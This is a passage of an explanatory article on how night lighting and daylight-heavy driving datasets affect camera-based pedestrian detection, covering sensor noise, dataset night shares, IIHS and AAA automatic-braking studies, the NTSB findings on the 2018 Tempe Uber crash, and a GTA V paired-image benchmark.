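# Day-night and lighting differences between driving datasets and real roads, and what they mean for perception safety

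## How light and training data shape what a driving camera detects

Many driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use cameras to find the road, other vehicles and people. Each image goes to a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and names its class, such as car or pedestrian. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel. Other software then uses the results to steer, warn or brake.

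The training examples come mostly from curated datasets, which are collections of real road images that people have selected and labelled. Most of these datasets contain mainly daylight images. On the road, a car's camera also records unlit lanes, low sun, tunnels, reflections on wet streets and the flashing lights of fire engines. Any difference between the images used to develop a model and those it processes in use is called a *distribution shift*. Engineers call the data they trained the model on source data, and data from the conditions where it must work target data.

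A detector can miss a pedestrian in the dark for two reasons, which a single night-time accuracy score does not separate. The camera may collect so little light from the pedestrian that they barely appear in the image. More light or a better sensor can fix this, but no amount of training helps much. In other cases, the pedestrian is visible to a person viewing the image, but the network misses them because its training images included few people who looked similar. Fixing that requires better training data.

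### From the lamp to the pixel

Light from the sun or a lamp falls on a surface, and some of it reflects towards the camera. The amount falling on the surface is measured in lux. An overcast day gives about 10,000 lux, a lit street at night about 10, and an unlit road 1 or less. The lens focuses the reflected light on a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells with one cell per pixel. While the sensor gathers light, a period called the exposure, photons knock electrons loose in each cell. The electronics then measure the charge of these electrons and convert it to a number.

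Photons arrive at random. A cell that collects N electrons on average will collect a few more or fewer each time, with a typical deviation of √N. The electronics add some error of their own, the read noise r. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

If a 1-millisecond exposure of a patch of road under that overcast sky gives each pixel 10,000 electrons, the random arrival of photons makes the count vary by about 100. A read noise of 5 electrons adds almost nothing, so the signal-to-noise ratio is near 100. Under street lamps at 10 lux, the same exposure would collect only 10 electrons. A 10-millisecond exposure would collect 100, but with an arrival noise of 10 the read noise matters, and the ratio is 100/√125, or about 9. On an unlit road at 1 lux, a 10-millisecond exposure would collect 10 electrons, for a ratio of 1.7. A network combines many pixels, so it can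 still detect a large object in noise that would hide a small or distant one.

Turning up the gain, the amplification of the signal, makes the picture brighter. It also amplifies the noise, except for a little that enters after the amplifier, so the signal-to-noise ratio barely improves. Improving it much takes more light or a longer exposure, and longer exposures blur anything that moves relative to the camera. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) photographed the same test track by day and by night. They cut their camera from 10 images a second to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and drove at about 9 miles an hour to avoid motion blur.

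Ordinary traffic moves faster than 9 miles an hour (about 14 km/h), which increases motion blur. Suppose a camera spreads 1,600 pixels over a 70-degree view, and a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. During a 30-millisecond exposure, the pedestrian's image blurs by six or seven pixels at 50 km/h, about a sixth of the pedestrian's width, compared with about two pixels at 9 miles an hour.

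A colour sensor also loses light, because each cell sits behind a filter that passes only part of the spectrum. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the recording of KITTI, an early and widely used driving dataset. Their car carried a pair of greyscale cameras beside the colour pair, because the colour cameras had lower resolution and were less sensitive to light.

Bright light can fill a sensor cell, which holds a limited number of electrons and records nothing further once full. With a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 5 electrons, the dynamic range (the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts that one image can hold) is about 2,000 to 1. The difference in brightness between a headlamp pointing at the camera and a dark coat is far greater than that. Many automotive cameras combine a short and a long exposure to extend the range, but LED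 lamps flicker, and a short exposure can record a lamp as off if it falls between pulses.

Bright lamps also degrade the rest of the image through lens flare, which is light that scatters inside the lens or windscreen and lands on the wrong pixels. If a pedestrian's coat yields 100 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it yields 50, the difference of 50 is well above the noise of about 11. If stray light from an oncoming headlamp then adds 1,000 electrons per pixel to both, the difference is still 50, but the noise grows to about 34. Software can subtract evenly spread stray light, but not the noise it adds.

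The last stage is image processing, which reconstructs colours, suppresses noise and compresses the range of brightness. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded street scenes from 50 cities in and around Germany with 16 bits of brightness (65,536 levels). They also released 8-bit versions (256 levels), compressing the values along a logarithmic curve. To make labelling easier, they adjusted the tones of each image separately, which made the images less realistic. A car whose camera processes images differently from the dataset's faces a distribution shift even in daylight.

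### Why night differs from dimmed daylight

A common simplification in image research, which Alam, Singh and Bazilinskyy, in *A Survey of Day-Night Illumination Domain Translation for Outdoor Vision*, use to connect older and newer methods, treats an image as a product:

I(x) = R(x) · L(x)

Here I(x) is the brightness at point x, R(x) is the share of light that the surface reflects, and L(x) is the light that falls on it. On a real road, the whole pattern of L changes at night. If L instead shrank a thousandfold everywhere, gain would restore the daytime picture with added noise, and darkened day images could serve as night training data.

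*Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) defines low-light driving scenes by a faint sky and sharp local light sources such as headlights, buildings and street lamps. Each source lights a small patch. A headlamp's light weakens with the square of distance, so a person at 50 metres receives a quarter of the light they would at 25. A low beam may also light their legs but leave their head and shoulders dark. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (2024), from the University of Galway and the camera supplier Valeo, cites ranges of about 50 metres for low beams and 150 metres for high beams. A car at high speed can need more than 100 metres to stop, but a pedestrian in black may become visible only at 10 metres.

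Cameras also record colours incorrectly at night. Different types of lamp tint neighbouring parts of the same street different colours, which causes errors in methods that correct for one overall colour of light. A red tail lamp that saturates the sensor appears as a white disc with a red rim. Wet asphalt reflects the lamps, so each one appears twice. Many objects lose their visible shape. A car 100 metres away appears as two red dots, without the wheels, windows or shadow underneath that identify it by day.

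Lighting also varies from one night scene to another. Wang and colleagues set up 12 arrangements on their test track, combining street lamps on both sides, one side or neither with the beams and rear lights of parked cars. Alam and colleagues point out that several different daytime scenes may match the same night image, because noise and saturation have removed the details that would distinguish them. In those parts of the image, a network's output is a guess even when its confidence is high.

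### How engineers score a detector

To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. A predicted box that matches a labelled object is a true positive (TP), a box with no matching object is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that the network missed is a false negative (FN). From these come the two basic measures:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the network's detections that are right.
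- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the labelled objects that it found.

A detection usually counts as matching a labelled object if their boxes have a high enough intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The minimum is often 0.5. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset from Boston and Singapore, instead uses the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, because a small position error can leave a thin object such as a pedestrian with no overlap.

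A network also gives each box a confidence. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes. For segmentation, the score is IoU counted in pixels, TP / (TP + FP + FN), and mIoU is its mean over the classes.

These scores do not capture some failures that matter at night. mAP does not show how many people a detector misses at the single confidence setting a car uses on the road. Pixel counts favour large objects, so Cordts and colleagues added a second score that gives small objects more weight. They also let their labellers mark unclear areas as "void", which the scoring ignores. This is reasonable by day, but at night those areas may contain pedestrians.

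### What changes between the dataset and the road

Even during the day, changes in light can alter a scene's appearance when nothing in it moves. Cordts and colleagues found that a segmentation network scored 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on their whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, so they sorted the images by outside temperature as a rough proxy for sunshine. The score rose by 4.5 points on cold-weather images and fell by 0.9 on warm ones. This fits their explanation, though temperature also affects other things in the scene, such as how people dress.

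The content of the scene may also change at night. Streets have fewer pedestrians and cyclists at midnight than at noon, and traffic moves at different speeds. A detector can score worse on night images even if darkness itself doesn't impair it, for instance because the classes it finds hardest make up more of the score.

A detector's overall error rate can rise when the mix of lighting conditions changes, even if the scenes within each condition stay the same. For example, a fleet that works evening shifts encounters a larger share of night scenes than a dataset recorded during office hours contains, so a detector that is worse at night will have a higher error rate there.

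Comparisons between real day and night data usually mix differences in appearance with differences in content. Caesar and colleagues tested detectors on their full validation set and on its night portion alone. The mAP of two camera-based detectors was 55% and 58% lower on the night portion, but a detector using only lidar also lost 36%. Lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses and hardly depends on outside light, so much of its loss must have other causes. Caesar and colleagues mention that their night scenes have very few objects and that poorly visible objects are harder to label. Subtracting 36 from 55 would not isolate the effect of darkness on cameras, because the detectors differ in which classes they are good at. Isolating it requires images of the same place, with the same objects, under different light.

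### How much night the datasets hold

Geiger and colleagues recorded all the published KITTI drives by day, on five dates in September and October 2011, and planned to record at night later. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left heavy rain and snow out of Cityscapes because they believed such conditions need their own methods and datasets. Their paper does not state the time of day, but the Cityscapes *dataset overview* lists "Daytime".

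BDD100K, a collection of dashcam clips that tens of thousands of US drivers uploaded, is the exception. The paper *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the numbers of day and night videos as approximately equal. The Galway count of the labelled images is less even, with about 42,000 by day, 32,000 at night and 6,000 at dusk or dawn. For Waymo Open, from the robotaxi company Waymo, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) lists 79 night scenes out of 798 for training and 23 out of 202 for validation.

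| Dataset | Night share | What people labelled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None | 3D boxes around moving objects in the camera's view | Geiger and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | None | Every pixel in 5,000 images; coarse outlines in 20,000 more | Cordts and colleagues |
| BDD100K | About 40% of labelled images | Boxes on one frame per clip; pixel labels for 10,000 images | Yu and colleagues; night count from *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* |
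| nuScenes | 11.6% of labelled frames | 3D boxes in 23 classes, two frames a second | Caesar and colleagues |
| Waymo Open | 10.2% of training and validation scenes | 3D boxes in lidar data; separate 2D boxes in camera images | Sun and colleagues |

Is a tenth too little? That depends on the yardstick. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, assembled over 8,000 hours of the chipmaker NVIDIA's own recordings from more than 10 countries. They matched the parts of their data to a target mix that they derived from real-world driving, and ended up with 84% day, 9% night and 7% twilight. By that measure nuScenes and Waymo Open are about right. But *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* cites an estimate that a quarter of travel happens at night, along with nearly 49% of fatal collisions. If so, a given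 distance driven at night brings almost three times as many fatal collisions as the same distance by day. A dataset that faithfully copies the hours people drive would still be thin where the deaths are. (Some of the disagreement may be over words: "night" can mean a sun well below the horizon, or just a labeller's impression of a dark picture.)

Labelled night images are scarce partly because they are hard to label. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per image for fine labels and quality control, even with images taken in good daylight. Two people labelling the same image gave 96% of the pixels the same class. A night image may not show the outline of a black car against a black hedge, so labelling takes longer and two careful people can draw different lines. As a result, datasets made specially for night driving stay small. NightCity, one of the better-known ones,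 has 4,297 images. Simulators can produce millions of perfectly labelled night images, but the lamps and darkness in them may not look real.

Labelling rules also affect the scores, and in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues had labellers mark every object visible in Waymo's camera images, independently of the lidar. A pedestrian hidden by darkness therefore has no box in the camera labels, and a detector that misses that pedestrian loses no points. Caesar and colleagues labelled an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so their labels can include people the camera could hardly have recorded. Night scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and a higher score on one does not mean a detector is safer.

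The Galway and Valeo researchers tested how much the share of night images in training data matters. They trained the same detector on sets of 32,000 BDD100K images, keeping the balance of classes nearly constant and changing only the proportion of day to night. Replacing about 10,000 day images with night ones in an all-day set improved night accuracy by 10%, and the reverse exchange in an all-night set improved daytime accuracy by 16%. An even split did best across conditions, and three other detector designs showed the same trend. Adding roughly 3,500 dusk and dawn images improved every version, by up to 7.6%, but it also made the sets about a tenth larger, which may account for some of the gain.

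### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a detector finds 95% of objects by day and 70% at night. If w is the share of objects that it meets at night, its misses per 100 objects are

5 × (1 − w) + 30 × w

On a test set with 10% night images, this gives 4.5 daytime misses + 3 night misses = 7.5. On a road with 40% night driving, it gives 3 + 12 = 15. The misses double even though the detector performs the same in each condition.

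The sum assumes that day and night images contain equally many objects. If night images contain half as many, which is plausible, the night share of objects in the test set drops to about 5% and the average shows only 6.3 misses. The average can also hide worse night detection after an update. A new version with 96.1% recall by day and 60% at night would have the same average on the original test set as the old one, but would miss a third more objects at night.

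In a published example of this, Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K and another on 30,000 images drawn at random from all hours. Their scores on the whole validation set were nearly equal, with AP of 28.1 and 28.3 (these scores look low because they average over increasingly strict overlap requirements). On non-daytime images, the daytime detector scored 23.6 and the mixed one 26.0, a difference that was barely visible in the overall scores. A third detector, trained only on non-daytime images, scored 25.3 on such images, slightly below the mixed one. In the Galway experiments, however, the all-night training set did best at night, so it is unclear whether daytime images help or hurt a detector meant only for the dark.

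Reporting night results separately works only if the dataset has enough night driving. The Waymo Open validation set has 23 night scenes of 20 seconds each, or less than eight minutes in total. Sun and colleagues count 620 individual cyclists in the lidar labels of the whole dataset. At that rate, the night scenes would contain about a dozen cyclists, and missing one would lower night-time recall for cyclists by about eight percentage points.

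## Pedestrians on unlit roads: automatic braking and the Tempe crash

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its software predicts a collision and the driver does not react. Automakers now fit it to nearly all new US vehicles with a weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Pedestrian AEB usually relies on a camera behind the windscreen, often together with a radar. Police record the crashes it fails to prevent, so researchers can measure its weakness at night on real roads as well as on test images.

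### Crashes with and without automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, produced the first study of real crashes to cover pedestrian AEB from a broad range of makers. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so that the same model was on the road with and without it. The sample contained 1,483 pedestrian crashes from police records in 18 states, and covered 12 makes and model years 2017 to 2020.

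Cars with AEB had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. Much of this gap came from differences in the cars and their drivers. After Cicchino adjusted for model, state, year, headlight rating, and the driver's age and sex, the reduction was 27% (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%). Hondas and Subarus account for more than two thirds of the crashes, so the estimate mostly reflects those two makers' systems.

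Insurance records do not show how much of a car's driving took place in the dark. To compare lighting conditions, Cicchino therefore needed another measure of exposure, and used crashes in which another vehicle hit the same cars from behind. A car's own AEB does little to prevent those. If AEB works in some condition, equipped cars should have fewer pedestrian crashes there for every time someone hits them from behind. Only some states recorded enough detail for this, which left 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 rear-end ones. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which the institute and its sister organisation sent to the US road safety regulator, includes the full results:

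| Light | Share of the 646 crashes | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 59% | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dark with street lighting, dawn or dusk | 30% | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | 11% | +32% | −25% to +133% |

The last row is the source of the widely repeated finding that pedestrian AEB does not work in the dark, and it is based on only about 70 crashes. The width of the interval suggests that if AEB cut the odds on unlit roads by the same 32% as in daylight, a sample this small would show a statistically significant reduction only about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant reduction is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that AEB does not work in the dark.

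The comparison between rows is stronger evidence. The results for unlit roads and daylight differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), and the confidence interval for unlit roads excludes a benefit as large as the daylight one. AEB was very probably less effective on unlit roads than elsewhere, but the data cannot show whether it prevented no crashes there or up to a quarter of them.

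High-beam assist, which switches the headlamps to high beam when the road ahead is clear, cannot explain why AEB showed no benefit on unlit roads. Buyers often got the two systems in a package. More than 70% of the crashed cars with AEB had high-beam assist, and most of those without AEB did not. Better headlamp use should therefore have made AEB look more effective at night, and it may have inflated the benefit under street lamps.

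Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Traffic on unlit roads is often fast, and Cicchino also found no benefit from automatic braking on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. The analysis adjusted for the speed limit, but police records do not include the cars' actual speeds. Automatic braking did help under street lamps, which suggests that light matters, since drunk drivers and tired pedestrians are also out at night on lit streets.

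Pedestrian crashes on unlit roads are more likely to be fatal than pedestrian crashes overall. IIHS and HLDI reported that 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020, but about 36% of the fatal ones, happened in the dark without lighting. They asked the regulator to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) that also works in those conditions.

### How far ahead a car must detect someone

Speed and darkness compound each other because a faster car must detect a pedestrian from further away. The distance a car needs to stop is

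d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay between detection and full braking, and a the deceleration. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car travels 8.3 metres before it slows and another 17.4 metres while braking. It needs about 26 metres.

If the detector finds the pedestrian at 20 metres, 11.7 metres remain for braking. The speed at impact is then √(16.7² − 2 × 8 × 11.7), or about 9.5 m/s, which is 34 km/h. Most of the speed disappears in the last few metres, so small losses of detection range are costly:

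| Distance at detection | Speed at impact, starting from 60 km/h |
|---|---|
| 26 m or more | The car stops in time |
| 20 m | 34 km/h |
| 15 m | 47 km/h |
| 10 m | 57 km/h |

According to the Galway researchers, a driver may first see a pedestrian in black from ten metres away. A car whose camera detected the pedestrian no sooner would hit them at almost full speed.

Image noise also lengthens the delay. To avoid braking for nothing, the software may wait until it detects the pedestrian in several images in a row. If noise makes the detector lose the pedestrian for a few images and adds 0.3 seconds to the wait, a car at 60 km/h travels another 5 metres. A test on single images would not reveal this delay.

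At 100 km/h the car needs 62 metres to stop, but low beams reach about 50. Even if a perfect detector found the pedestrian at the edge of the beam, the car would still hit them at about 50 km/h. Better training data cannot prevent that crash. The car needs high beams, a sensor that does not depend on visible light, or a lower speed. At 40 km/h, the speed of many track tests, the car can stop in 13 metres, so passing such a test is weak evidence that it would stop in time on a fast country road.

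### Same darkness, different cars

A shortage of light does not fully explain automatic braking's failures in the dark. IIHS tested eight small SUVs from eight makers on a covered track in full darkness. Most did worse than by day, and worse on low beams than on high beams, but results varied widely, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). A Toyota C-HR did best on low beams, even when testers fitted it with headlamps that IIHS rated poor. The two worst, a Honda CR-V and a Volvo XC40, had headlamps rated good.

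Radar did not explain the ranking either. The only car with radar alone, a Volkswagen Taos, performed equally by day and by night, as expected of a sensor that supplies its own signal, but it was the worst car in daylight. Two cars with cameras and no radar did about as well in the dark as three that had both. The track was equally dark for all of them, so much of the variation must come from the cameras, the software and the data used to develop it.

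A later IIHS experiment varied the lighting and the pedestrian's clothes separately. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy moving across a crosswalk. They set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux (US federal guidance recommends 20). The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket on top or reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints.

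Across 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Subaru stopped completely in every run but one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of light. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average speed reductions. For the other two cars, on low beams, they were:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
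|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Each figure averages only about four runs, so small differences between cells may be chance. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. The experiment also covered only three cars, so it cannot show how common these failures are.

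Even so, it contains both kinds of failure. When the dummy wore black, the Honda and the Mazda slowed more with 20 lux of road lighting than with none. They also slowed more on high beams, by 40% and 68% on the unlit track. This suggests that the cameras had lacked light in the darker runs. The reflective strips send headlamp light back towards the car and make a person easier for a driver to recognise, but neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore them. At 20 lux, both had slowed for the same dummy without strips.

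### Why reflective strips might defeat a detector

The explanations below for why this happened are inferences, because the makers do not publish their training data or the detector's output for each frame.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that reflective strips on black clothing may look like separate segments instead of a complete human form. A person watching the strips move recognises someone walking, even if the body between them is invisible, but a network trained mainly on people with visible heads, torsos and legs may not. The Mazda's results fit this idea. On an unlit road, it slowed more for the reflective jacket, which brightens the whole torso, than for black clothes.

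Another possible cause is overexposure in the camera. A strip that sends headlamp light straight back can saturate the pixels it covers and spread flare over neighbouring ones. The camera may also shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the person. But if overexposure explained the Mazda's results, the jacket, which has a larger reflective area, should have caused it more trouble than black clothes did. Overexposure remains a plausible cause for the Honda, which slowed for neither the jacket nor the strips.

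A third explanation is that the software may ignore reflective stripes on a person because it has learned to ignore them on road signs, posts and construction barrels. A car that braked for all of these false alarms would be unusable.

Differences in sensors may help explain why two of the three cars failed. Two of the three had radar as well as a camera. The 2019 Subaru Forester had only cameras, and if the 2023 model did too, the two cars with radar were the ones that failed. Reflective cloth should hardly change a radar echo, so their software may have required the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking. The Forester has two cameras and can measure an object's distance from the difference between their views, which may let it detect an object in the road even when the shape is odd.

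A follow-up test with matt white tape in the same pattern could separate some of these causes, because it would keep the broken-up shape but remove the strong reflection. If the cars still failed, saturation could not be the reason.

The experiment also shows a distribution shift between official tests and the road. In the regular IIHS test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest night rating. Kidd and Spivey warn that the standard dummies may encourage makers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend that testers vary the clothing.

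### Whether newer cars do better at night

IIHS published its first night ratings of pedestrian automatic braking, based on track tests, in August 2022. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) lists only four of 23 vehicles as "superior", and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. Carmakers then had a reason to improve their systems, since IIHS ratings influence buyers, and the US braking rule and the European ratings from Euro NCAP have also added tests in the dark.

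The clearest comparison over time is the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), which repeated a 2019 night test with later versions of the same cars: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. None of the cars avoided the pedestrian dummy in 2019, but the later versions avoided it in 60% of runs, although results varied by model. All these runs were at 40 km/h, with the dummy crossing straight ahead.

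AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) also tested the full outfit of US road workers, fluorescent clothing with reflective bands. Kidd and Spivey had left open whether a bright background between the strips would restore the human shape. By day, the outfit did not worsen performance, and the cars avoided a collision in 95% of runs. At night, its effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

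Progress has also varied by vehicle type. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first pedestrian ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups. Of 11 models, two earned the top rating, three were acceptable, four were marginal and two, which had no AEB, were poor. The weaker systems failed to slow enough in most night runs with an adult dummy, and some did much worse on low beams. Several vehicles had more trouble with a child by day than with an adult at night. IIHS suspects the cause is their tall bonnets, which can hide a small dummy from a sensor near the mirror as the vehicle gets close, a problem that more light would not fix.

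A Swedish study of crashes between 2015 and 2020, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (2023), found a smaller overall benefit than Cicchino did. Systems with pedestrian detection reduced risk by 8%, according to U.S. DOT's summary, *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024). Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) extended the Swedish work to crashes up to 2022 in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*. Almost all the cars in these studies were designed before the night ratings existed, so the studies cannot show whether better track results have led to fewer deaths on unlit roads.

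### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The evidence in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), mostly suggests causes other than a failure to detect her in the dark.

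The road was lit. Six street lamps stood within about 180 metres of the crash site, and police found five of them working. Radar and lidar supply their own signals, so the car did not depend on that light. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and moving at 71 km/h. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software allowed, the car would have needed about 38 metres to stop.

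What followed was a series of wrong labels:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
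| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes of label mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The woman had been walking steadily towards the car's path for several seconds, but each time her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

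The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the employee take over, but no alarm alerted her during that second. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

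The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and moving at 70 km/h 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. But even without the suppression, Uber's software could not have braked that hard in time, because it also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds.

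The employee was the last safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight, but not darkness.

### What the dark video can and cannot show

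NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, although footage from the car's dashboard camera makes it look unavoidable. In the footage, the woman appears out of apparent blackness, shoes first, about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than on the recording, which suffered from the camera's limited quality. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in similar dark clothing and reported seeing the colleague from 194 metres. The officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew where to look, so an ordinary driver would have noticed the woman later, but that distance left a large margin.

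The self-driving system's forward camera also did not show the woman until about two seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 38 metres away, almost exactly the distance it needed to stop. Even a system relying on those dark images could therefore have removed most of the impact speed if it had recognised her at once and braked hard.

Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its AEB would have avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out any effect of darkness on them. In the IIHS track tests, the smaller Volvo XC40 was one of the two worst cars on low beams.

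Uber simulated the crash with a version of its software from six months later. That version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. In the simulation, it classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber's engineers already knew which case they had to solve, so the result doesn't show how the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians. But it supports the view that the original design was at fault, since the main changes were in the software.

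Darkness may still have contributed to the crash. The cameras were meant to help classify objects, but in the NTSB's timeline every label came from radar or lidar. In daylight, a camera might have identified a pedestrian early. A steady "pedestrian" label could have changed the predicted path, because the software could sometimes predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it classified someone as a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB did not test whether daylight would have made this difference. A person walking beside a bicycle is an unusual sight even by day and has the outline of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so the software might still have chosen the wrong label with a clearer image.

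## Measuring the effect of light with paired images

*Paired images* show the same place by day and at night, ideally with the same objects in it. Researchers would need them to determine whether the Uber car's cameras would have recognised the woman in Tempe by day.

The objects on a road change between drives, so driving one route twice is not enough to get paired images. For *DrivIng* (2026), Rößle, Xie and colleagues recorded the same 18 kilometres by day, at dusk and at night. An average frame held 20.6 labelled objects by day, 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. Most of the 12 object classes kept roughly the same proportions, but pedestrians using wheelchairs and similar aids did not appear at night. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) reports that only bicycles had a clearly different share in NightCity than in daytime images. Even when the classes match, objects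 can differ in size and crowding, and *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) attributes part of the change in a detector's behaviour between driving conditions to these differences. Measures of the distance between two whole datasets also respond to what is in the pictures, so they do not isolate the effect of light either.

### One scene, nine renderings

A simulator can change the light and keep everything else. Chianese, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *PairedGTA*, did this with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their program picks a place in the game's city, positions a camera car there and adds up to three road users nearby, such as cars, motorcycles or pedestrians. It stores the camera position, the surroundings and every object's identity and position as a scene description, S. The game then draws scene k under each condition i:

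X(k, i) = R(S(k), c(i))

Here R is the game's renderer, c(i) is a combination of light and weather, and X(k, i) is the resulting image. Day, sunset and night, each in clear weather, rain and fog, make nine images per place. The program took about 34 seconds to produce all nine on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. The dataset covers just over 100 places.

Because S stays the same, a pixel that shows a road sign by day shows the same sign at night. If a network labels it differently, the change in light or weather is the cause. The game sometimes moves an object unexpectedly, so Chianese and colleagues recommend checking the images by hand. Programs that turn daytime photographs into night ones can also produce pairs, but they may alter textures and outlines.

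The game does not reveal which object each pixel belongs to. Chianese and colleagues therefore ran SegFormer-B5, a large segmentation network, on the clear daytime image of each place and used its output as *pseudo-labels*, meaning labels that a model produces in place of a person. They kept only the pixels where its confidence was above 0.6. Then they tested eight networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on the other images. The score for class c under condition i is

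ξ(c, i) = (pixels with pseudo-label c that the network labels c under condition i) / (all pixels with pseudo-label c)

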